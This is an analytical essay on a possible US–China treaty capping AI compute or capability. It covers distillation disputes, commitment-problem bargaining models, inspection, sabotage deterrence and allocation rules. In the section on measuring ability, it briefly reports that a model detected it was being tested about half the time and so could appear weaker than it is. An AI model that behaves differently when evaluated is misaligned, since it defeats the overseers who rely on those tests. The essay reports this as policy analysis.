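MIRI's researchers use the threefold estimate. Amodei gave ChinaTalk a rate of roughly fourfold, but he was describing the cost of a given quality, which also falls when chips get cheaper. The row for a 1.5-fold gain covers the possibility that many past improvements came from using known methods in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in compute would keep the follower below the ceiling for almost six years.

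Copying should shorten these times. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, on Epoch's estimate, and if a company published a model at the ceiling, the follower would have one immediately, though a treaty might forbid publication. Even the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's remarks in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so waiting can use up much of a lead. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's rivals could keep advancing during those months, whereas under a ceiling they could reach Anthropic's level but not pass it.

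The US government considers distillation one of the main ways Chinese developers keep up. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai among the accused. The agencies dated the practice to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies described companies sending requests through many routes to get unauthorised access, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

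China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. Much of its reply defended distillation as a normal practice. According to National Law Review, the ministry also said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

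Chinese developers could probably reach a ceiling before long on either government's account, partly by copying if the agencies are right, or by their own work if Mao Ning is right. The difference matters because American companies could slow copying by detecting and blocking it, but they couldn't block methods that Chinese researchers invent. Treasury Secretary Bessent was untroubled by distillation when he spoke on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That is reassuring while American developers keep advancing, but a ceiling would stop them, and a follower who only copied could still catch up.

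### Warheads and factories

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of an advantage that stops mattering after a point. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two former analysts at the US Defense Department, published the best-known calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise those figures only to 39% and 77%, because the first 400 would already have destroyed most of what was worth attacking.

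The United States nevertheless had over 31,000 warheads at its peak in 1967, and the Soviet Union later had even more. Planners wanted spares in case an attack destroyed much of the arsenal, and they hoped more accurate weapons could hit the enemy's missiles before launch. The earlier American monopoly on the bomb had not brought domination either. It lasted four years, until August 1949, and in that time the United States could not keep the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin.

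The comparison fails for the economy, where extra compute keeps adding to output, but it works better for military security. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so even a large American lead in AI would not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage unless it helped find and disable those weapons or stop them in flight. A ceiling that kept AI from doing this would let China accept much less compute than the United States without risking domination.

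Industry is a better guide to the economic value of scale. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War and Japan about 76,000, and the extra planes kept adding to American strength. Production also got cheaper with experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. At that rate, a manufacturer that has built ten times as many planes as its rival needs less than half as much labour for the next one.

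If AI services follow a similar pattern, the United States could lower its costs faster by running more of them, and its lead would compound even under the ceiling. But the first country to develop a technology doesn't always become its largest producer. America's Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. China could do the same with AI in robots and machines, where its factories give it the advantage in scale.

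### The proposal from Altman and Brockman

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his sequel, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of ceiling. Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They worry that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its builders had given it exactly the goals they intended. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

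They add that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said the details would matter a lot. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

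Altman and Brockman ask nothing of China by name. They describe advanced AI as vital to the security of "countries" in general, and say developers must keep competing "commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. They come closest to a demand on Chinese companies in their last lines, where they write that every frontier lab should be willing to forgo superintelligence if building it would mean surrendering human control. They propose no treaty, inspections or limit on chips.

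In September, OpenAI had been a little more specific, calling for international standards that would cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. China's leading developers publish many open models. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says that no single country or laboratory should gain outsized power, and that international coordination is where OpenAI most clearly needs government help. Taken literally, his remark about countries rules out an American decisive strategic advantage as well as a Chinese one.

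The statement leaves open whether developers would pass each threshold separately or together. Suppose both countries are at the first threshold and reaching the next one takes ten times as much compute. If each developer may go ahead as soon as its own safeguards are ready, an American company with ten times as many chips could start immediately, while a Chinese rival whose chip stock stayed constant might wait about two years for better methods. The American lead would reopen at each threshold. If nobody may go ahead until both countries can, the leader gains much less from its extra chips.

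### Limiting ability instead of compute

Limiting the compute that goes into models preserves a lead, whereas limiting the models' ability erodes it. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, both countries freeze their stocks, and methods improve threefold a year in both, American models keep improving and stay about two years ahead. If the countries instead limit ability to the level American models have already reached, Chinese models catch up in about two years. Chinese critics of lock-in should therefore prefer a limit on ability, and American critics who want to preserve the lead should prefer the compute freeze.

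Amodei wants to preserve the US lead, and his sequel considers a legal limit on the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but he would rather block models that are too capable for their safeguards, according to UA.News. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules starts with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and adds tests of a company's revenue or research spending. Anthropic eventually wants to base the rules on ability instead, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

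Ability is much harder to measure. OpenAI prefers to use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as a logarithm, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, that model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor models better.

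The measure has a serious gap because, as Pachocki acknowledges, reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A ceiling set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have done little to stop the reasoning models that followed. This is one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. Even so, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much progress now comes from using compute more efficiently.

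A treaty would make the measurement problems worse. OpenAI's main scores come from its private code, which it would be very unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The two governments would need test material that no developer had trained on and an agreement on who would keep it secret.

Other tests of ability also have weaknesses. According to Rodriguez, researchers found that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could appear to be below a ceiling it had already passed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams (2026). MIRI's draft limits FLOP instead because developers can estimate compute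 in advance.

### How to tell whether a lead is growing

Once a cap was in force, the two governments could watch for signs that the American lead was shrinking or growing.

| What to track | Sign of decay | Sign of compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Months between the first American and first Chinese model to pass the same new test | Falls from test to test | Rises from test to test |
| Chinese progress after American companies block distillation | Continues at the same rate | Slows sharply |
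| Serious software flaws that only one country's AI can find | Become rarer | Become more common |
| Cost of completing the same task with AI in each country | Converges | American cost falls faster |
| Output per worker in industries that use AI heavily | China catches up | American advantage widens |

The gap in months needs the most careful measurement. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a distilled model may do well on familiar tests but badly on unfamiliar problems. Tests that neither country's developers have seen would measure the gap more accurately. Under a ceiling on ability, the gap should fall to zero anyway, because American models would stop improving when they reached the ceiling.

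Costs and output would then be more informative. If American industries kept extending their lead for several years after Chinese models had reached the ceiling, the most likely AI-related explanation would be that the United States had more chips running its models. If the lead stayed the same, the United States would be keeping the benefit of its head start without adding to it. A shrinking lead would suggest that China was making better use of equally capable AI, whatever the compute ratio.

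## Why each side doubts the other's promises

The US and China might never sign a compute cap, even if it would leave both better off. Each government has to consider what the other will do once the treaty has changed their relative strength, and no court could force either to keep its word. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades as a cause of war, and much of their reasoning applies to a cap.

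### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski developed power transition theory in the 1950s. It holds that peace is safest when one country is clearly the strongest, and that the danger of war grows as a challenger catches up. In this theory, the likely aggressor is the challenger, while it is still the weaker of the two. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) contrasts this with the older balance-of-power theory, which holds that countries of roughly equal strength keep the peace and that a much stronger country is likely to attack.

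The challenger must also be dissatisfied. In this theory, the leading country and its friends divided the benefits of the international order before the challenger became powerful, and they seldom offer it more than a small share. The challenger gains on them mainly through growth at home, which comes from a large population, rising productivity and a government that can mobilise both.

The two theories lead to opposite advice about a cap. An equal ceiling would bring China to parity, which should reduce tensions if balance-of-power theory is right but would be the most dangerous point if Organski's power transition theory is right. A freeze would preserve the imbalance that is safe under power transition theory, but a treaty that held China in second place could also make China more dissatisfied.

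Critics doubt that overtaking has any special importance. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that it is only one type of power shift. In their account, a rising state demands changes as soon as it expects to gain from them, and others grant them as it grows stronger, so grievances don't build up until they cause a major war. A major counterexample is the United States, which overtook Britain without a war between them. The moment of overtaking also depends on the measure. China's economy passed America's about a decade ago when adjusted for local prices, but is still smaller at market exchange rates. Compute ratios also depend on how compute is measured.

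### Fearing the peace that comes later

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state rejects a deal it would otherwise accept because it expects the other state to have reason to break the deal later.

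A declining state may attack even if the two states understand each other perfectly and it doesn't expect its rival to attack. It fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder without a war, because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

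A similar problem arises when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use his improved position to demand more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A concession on compute likewise makes the country that receives it stronger in the next negotiation.

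*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found a common cause behind these cases. A country that is weak now but rising has to concede enough to its stronger rival to prevent a war. It can't concede more today than everything there is to divide, so any further concessions have to come later, when it will be strong enough to refuse them. The deal fails if power shifts in one step by more than the combined losses the two countries avoid by not fighting.

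In Fearon and Powell's commitment models, the country losing ground starts the war, whereas Organski expected the challenger to start it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which supports the models. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to evidence against them. The models imply that a rising state should keep the peace while it grows stronger, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War. Japan attacked the United States after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. A rising country has less reason to wait if its rival can stop its rise, so using export controls to hold China back may weaken its reasons to keep the peace.

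### A two-period version

Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining country would win a contest with probability p today, or p − D in the next period. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, but the contest destroys a share d of it. A contest today is therefore worth 2p(1 − d) to the declining country.

If it accepts a deal instead, it can receive at most 1 today. In the next period the rising country needs to offer it only what it could win by fighting then, which is (p − D)(1 − d). The declining country refuses every deal when

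2p(1 − d) > 1 + (p − D)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

(p + D)(1 − d) > 1

Suppose p is 0.8 and d is 0.1, so that a contest today is worth 1.44 to the declining country. If its chance of winning later falls by 0.2, a deal can be worth up to 1.54, so it accepts. If its chance falls by 0.4, the best possible deal is worth only 1.36, so it refuses. It refuses every deal once the fall exceeds about 0.31.

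Yet even with a fall of 0.4, both countries would prefer some division to a contest. If the declining country received 0.75 in each period, it would get 1.5 in total instead of 1.44, and the rising country would get 0.5 instead of 0.36. But in the second period the rising country could demand 0.64 instead of the 0.25 it had agreed to, and the declining country would have to accept. Both can foresee this, so they fail to reach a deal in the first period.

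The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is who keeps what the two countries save in later periods by not fighting. In this version, as in Fearon's, the rising country keeps all of it, while in Powell's the declining country does. The second is the number of periods, because the declining country can collect its large payment only while it is still strong but suffers the loss of power in every period afterward. The table gives the smallest fall in the declining country's chance of winning that breaks the deal, with p and d as before and later periods counting as much as the present.

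| Number of periods | If the rising country keeps the later savings | If the declining country keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| No end | Close to zero | 0.11 |

A fall of 0.2 is harmless over two periods but breaks a ten-period deal in both versions. Leaders who care about the distant future therefore have more trouble agreeing than those who look only a few years ahead.

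The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose there are three periods and the declining country keeps the later savings. If its chance of winning a contest drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in one step, it prefers a contest to a deal. If its chance drops to 0.6 and then to 0.4, the deal holds, because the rising country is still weak enough in the middle period to keep making concessions. Washington would therefore find a slow Chinese climb towards a ceiling easier to accept than a fast one, even if both ended in the same place.

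### Where an AI race differs from a war

The contest in the model can represent an AI race without limits, and d can represent the losses from racing, including the risk of a disaster. A dangerous race makes the commitment problem easier to solve. In the two-period version with a fall of 0.4, the deal holds if racing destroys more than about 17% of the prize.

An AI race differs from the war in the model, where the winner takes everything. The race has no fixed end, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, and the country that falls behind would still have its own AI systems and nuclear weapons. The model fits best if AI can give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and much less well if a lead only brings more exports and faster growth.

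Fearon's model also assumes that the countries are at peace and that power will shift whatever they agree. But the United States and China are already racing, and a cap would itself change how power shifts. Negotiators could therefore partly set D through the treaty, an option that German and Russian leaders lacked in 1914.

Finally, nobody knows either country's chance of winning a race. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that leaders have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Each country might enter a race because it overestimates its own chances, a possibility that a commitment model leaves out.

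### The same fear in both capitals

Washington's fear fits the model. Suppose the United States would win a race today with probability 0.8, and an equal cap would lower that to 0.5 as China built up to the limit. That fall of 0.3 is just inside the breaking point over two periods and well beyond it over ten. China could promise not to use its new strength to press the United States on Taiwan or trade. But the promise would only matter once China had the chips, and by then Washington would have little means of enforcing it.

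A freeze removes this fear. If the treaty holds the American chance at 0.8, D is zero and Washington has no reason to race now rather than later. But if Beijing had expected its chance to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the freeze would cut what it could win in a later contest from 0.45 to 0.18 per period. Washington could offer to make up the difference with chip deliveries or access to its market. However, it would still have five times as much compute as China, and in each later period it would need to give China little more than 0.18 to keep it from racing. An American promise to keep giving more than that would be no more credible than the Chinese promise under the equal ceiling.

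The freeze that reassures Washington during the treaty also leaves China exposed if the treaty ends. An American president who withdrew could start racing that day with 10 million chips against China's 2 million, and neither side could rely on a sunset clause to change that unless the stocks had changed first. Under an equal ceiling that both had reached, neither would have such a head start.

China should accept a freeze if its leaders expect an all-out race otherwise, but not if they expect to keep closing the gap without a cap. A race today with a 20% chance of winning is worth 0.36 to China over two periods. The freeze is worth at least that much, and more if China receives any of the savings.

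If American controls are widening the gap instead, China is the declining country. In the two-period version, it still would not choose a contest, because its chance of winning is too low. But in Powell's version with no final period, its starting chance doesn't matter, and a fall of more than 0.11 in that chance is enough to make it choose a contest. This gives a more formal reason to take seriously the earlier warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought the American lead was about to become permanent.

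Fearon mentions that a rising state can ease this distrust by giving up or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too. China could agree to catch up slowly, for example, if the United States put some of its chips where it could not use them. Both would be giving up power now, which is easier to check than a promise about later behavior.

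### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity from the uranium mine onward and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

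Moscow objected to that order because it would have had to open its mines and factories and give up its own bomb programme while America kept its bombs, then trust Washington to complete the last stage. It also objected to losing its veto in an organisation where the Americans had a reliable majority. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and detailed controls would follow. Washington feared that the United States would disarm and then never get the inspections. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

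The plan would have stopped the shift in power that Washington feared by keeping the Soviet Union from acquiring a bomb. But the United States would still have known how to build more weapons after disposing of its own. A freeze on chips would leave the United States with a similar advantage, because American developers would keep their larger stock of chips and their experience using them.

Negotiators could divide a compute treaty into smaller steps than Baruch could. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, and a few could destroy several cities. Each side now has millions of chips, so the two countries could take turns idling or moving small batches, and neither would take a large risk at once. Small steps would not help if one country did not want an agreement. Stalin was already building his own bomb and might have refused even better terms.

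### What inspectors would learn

Inspections are the usual answer to distrust, but they can reveal information that a rival could use against the inspected country. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan partly because it underestimated the Japanese army. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the mistake because Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

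Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no illegal missiles has also learned where the legal ones are. A state may therefore reject inspections even if it intends to obey the treaty, and its rival can't tell whether it plans to cheat.

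Some technologies make this doubt worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling its military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) discusses two cases from that paper. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell from other buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

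Data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power, but one site may serve a chatbot, a research team and an intelligence agency. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, connections between chips, network traffic and details of the run itself. Daley points out that the same information could show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. For China, disclosing it would give others a list of targets for hacking and export controls.

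More powerful analysis doesn't necessarily build trust, because it can also expose secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments if combined with satellite images and hiring data. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems might find in today's records. Daley describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying shares less, the missing data increases doubt about its compliance, and politicians on the other side demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

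Politicians also decide how much doubt is acceptable. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from what seismographs could detect. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

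Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about data centres. They think countries could not check rules on data centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious work. Owners would install hardware that records what the chips do, and a data centre that both countries had examined would check the records without showing either side the contents. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armed forces will run secret work on the same kind of chips. They also call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

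This would solve the problem only if both governments trusted the hardware. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to verify exactly what the monitors collected and kept, but thinks it is unproven that any system could guarantee this against a hostile state. So far, researchers have measured and reduced information leaks only in a few narrow tasks. However, according to a New Books Network summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

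### Threats of sabotage

Without a treaty, a country that expects to lose the race may try to stop it. Goldstein and Salib worry that just expecting a leap in AI could lead either country to start a war while it still had a chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory, also finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

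Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 to turn this danger into a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance could sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks on training runs or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If both countries knew this, neither should expect such a bid to succeed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

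Such a threat could support a cap. Fearon notes that a declining state would have no need to attack early if it could commit to fighting later, because its bargaining position would not weaken. If the United States could reliably disable Chinese data centres five years from now, it could worry less about letting China fill them today. China would gain the same protection against an American breakout. However, the threat must still work when it is needed, and a country can spread its data centres over many sites or put them underground. Carrying out an attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. Forethought has similar doubts about the mutual threats in the *AI 2040* scenario.

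The threat also becomes dangerous if striking first brings a large advantage. By Powell's formula, if war destroys 10% of what the two countries are fighting over, no division satisfies both once attacking rather than being attacked raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but cannot safely turn their backs. The prospect of future cooperation does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, and even in 1914 the advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis. Secret cyberattacks on AI projects could raise that concern much sooner, since the victim might not know who was responsible or whether more attacks were under way.

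### A warning instead of a limit

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on covered chips and let a joint technical body monitor it. Neither country would have to limit the size of its runs, so the agreement itself would change their relative compute very little. This avoids much of the commitment problem, but not the problem of inspection.

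He expects this to appeal to both sides only if both expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to respond to a surprise must also cost more than a country could gain by hiding its work. If a lead in AI could be decisive, the country ahead would refuse to give the warning, even though the country behind would welcome it. American officials who talk about winning the race are therefore unlikely to accept even this agreement, unless they come to doubt that the United States would win.

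Verification could also be too slow, because a report that arrives after a developer has trained and copied the model is too late to act on. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as tighter inspections or a loss of market access. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. The United States and China would have to do the equivalent work for AI much faster, and could start with joint tests before agreeing to any treaty.

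Goldstein and Salib go further, proposing that the two countries build their most advanced AI together. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run a joint laboratory, and the governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would get each new model at the same time, so neither would have to fear the other's next advance. The laboratory would need to stay ahead of every other project, and each country would need to be confident that the other was not secretly building something better. Inspectors could focus on the few sites capable of that, but they would still need physical access.

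## Equal or unequal ceilings, and how to set them

Even if inspection worked, the two governments would still have to agree on a compute ceiling for each country. Climate negotiators have argued since the early 1990s about how to share a limited total of emissions, and in 1922 the naval powers signed a treaty with unequal ceilings. The governments could copy rules from either precedent.

### Five rules from the climate talks

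The 1997 Kyoto Protocol used grandfathering. It set rich countries' limits as a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990: 93% for the United States, 92% for the European Union and 94% for Japan. Defenders argue that people built power stations and factories when nobody limited emissions, so a sudden cut would punish them for decisions that were reasonable at the time. The main objection is that the largest allowances go to whoever polluted most.

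Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, argued for equal shares per person in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). In their view, the atmosphere belongs to everyone, so a villager in India has the same claim on it as a driver in Texas. Critics reply that people's needs differ, for example between cold and mild countries, and that rich countries would have to cut very fast or buy enormous numbers of allowances.

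In the early 1990s, the Global Commons Institute, a small British group, proposed a compromise called contraction and convergence. Total world emissions shrink to a safe level, while each country's allowance moves from its present emissions to an equal share per person by an agreed date. This gives rich countries time to adjust, but poor countries have to wait for equality, and the rule ignores what rich countries emitted before it began.

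In 1997 Brazil proposed that rich countries share the burden of cutting emissions according to how much each country's past emissions had contributed to global warming, on the principle that polluters should pay. The usual objections are that most of the early polluters are dead and didn't know they were doing harm, and that each country's share depends on the year the count starts.

Finally, the UN climate convention of 1992 gave developing countries lighter duties, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", because they had done less to cause climate change, had less money to address it and still needed to grow. The Kyoto Protocol therefore set no limits on China's emissions. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would limit American emissions without also committing developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.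 China became the largest emitter about a decade after the protocol was signed. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators gave up on a common formula and let each country choose its own target.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose a cap lets the two countries together hold 100 units of compute, the amount they hold today. The table assumes that the United States now has ten times as much compute as China, and that about 340 million people live in the United States and 1.4 billion in China. It uses International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, which put American output at about $31 trillion and Chinese output at about $19 trillion, or $41 trillion after adjusting for China's lower prices. The last column shows how high the combined cap would have to be for the United States to keep every chip it has now.

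| Rule | United States | China | Whom it favours | Total at which the US keeps all its chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 91 | 9 | United States, strongly | 100 |
| Size of economy, market exchange rates | 61 | 39 | United States, but China gains fourfold | 149 |
| Equally by state | 50 | 50 | China, compared with today | 182 |
| Size of economy, adjusted for prices | 43 | 57 | China | 211 |
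| Population | 20 | 80 | China, strongly | 455 |
| Halfway through a ten-year path to equality by state | 70 | 30 | United States at first, then neither | 129 |
| Halfway through a ten-year path to equality per person | 55 | 45 | United States for almost six years, then China | 164 |

Every allocation rule except one based on present holdings moves compute to China. How much moves depends partly on choices that have little to do with chips. For example, measuring the two economies at local prices instead of market exchange rates shifts 18 units to China and turns an American majority into a Chinese one. If AI raises growth, an allowance based on the size of the economy also means that the country that uses its compute better gets a larger allowance.

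Present holdings are disputed as well. A compute ratio of five would give China 17 units instead of 9.

On the two converging paths, the American share falls by the same amount every year:

American share after t years = 91 − (91 − final share) × t / 10

If the final share is 20, the two countries draw level after about 5.8 years. The United States would have the strongest reason to leave the agreement shortly before then, while it still had more chips, so most of what China would gain from the path depends on the United States keeping its promise.

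A ceiling would give China the right to hold chips, but China would still have to obtain them. If the 100 units stand for the 15.4 million H100-equivalents that the two countries owned at the end of 2025, China would have to add about 6.3 million to reach an equal split. McGuire calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Even those imports would raise China's holdings only from 9 units to about 29.

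Brazil's rule would help China less than it might expect. If the countries had to cut their chips in proportion to past use, and past use was ten to one like current holdings, each would lose the same percentage and the result would be grandfathering again. A stricter version would give each country the same total compute over time, including what it has already used. But the world's stock of AI chips roughly triples every year, so all the computing AI chips have ever done amounts to less than a year's work by today's stock. Evening out past use over ten years would therefore shift an equal split only to about 46 percent for the United States and 54 percent for China.

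Lighter duties for developing countries would mean a cap on the United States and a looser one, or none, on China. It is hard to imagine the Senate accepting that after Kyoto. China's claim to lighter duties has also weakened. China still calls itself a developing country, but in September 2025 it said it would no longer seek special treatment on that basis in new World Trade Organization talks.

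### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution but accounts for roughly an eighth of emissions today, so counting past emissions makes a large difference. Past computation leaves behind trained models and knowledge of how to build them, which are useful, rather than a lasting pollutant.

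Compute is also an asset, whereas emissions are an unwanted by-product of making things countries want, such as electricity and steel. Part of compute's military value comes from having more of it than a rival. Agarwal and Narain start from the premise that nobody made or owns the atmosphere, but companies designed, built and paid for the chips. A case for equal compute per person would need another basis, such as the equal right to develop AI that Chinese officials assert.

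This difference affects trading. Under Kyoto, countries could sell allowances they didn't need, and everyone gained because a cut helped the climate equally wherever it happened. If China had 80 units of allowance and could use only 20, it could sell the rest to American companies at a high price. But the sale would restore the American lead that the allowance was meant to end, so Beijing might prefer to leave the rest unused.

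The choice between equal and unequal ceilings depends most on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the largest training runs, dividing the total compute between the two countries does nothing to reduce it. A 91–9 split is as dangerous as a 50–50 split if one developer on either side can still train the model that everyone fears. The natural rule would then be a per-run limit, the same for both countries, because a larger population or economy doesn't justify a riskier experiment. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, takes this approach by banning the development of AI systems above a single worldwide threshold.

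The total matters if the danger comes from huge numbers of AI workers, such as ones that do AI research. Even then, the total need not shrink as emissions must. If the two governments considered 182 units safe, the United States could keep all its chips while China added enough to match it. At recent growth rates the world would reach that total in about seven months, but the split would be equal only if nearly all the new chips went to China.

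### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships and battlecruisers, the capital ships that planners expected to decide the next naval war. Japan could least afford the race. Its naval budget had risen more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending, and its economy shrank by more than 8% in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The United States could most easily afford to continue, but Congress and the public wanted to spend less.

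On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that Britain, the United States and Japan build no capital ships for ten years, scrap the ones under construction and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's delegation disputed the baseline, claiming that the three countries' existing strengths stood at 147:100:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

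Japan wanted 70% because its navy had calculated that it needed at least that much to beat the American fleet near Japan. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60%. In public, Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent", citing Japan's geographical position. Hughes quoted the remark in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* and told the ambassador to press Tokyo to give way. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew how little Tokyo would settle for.

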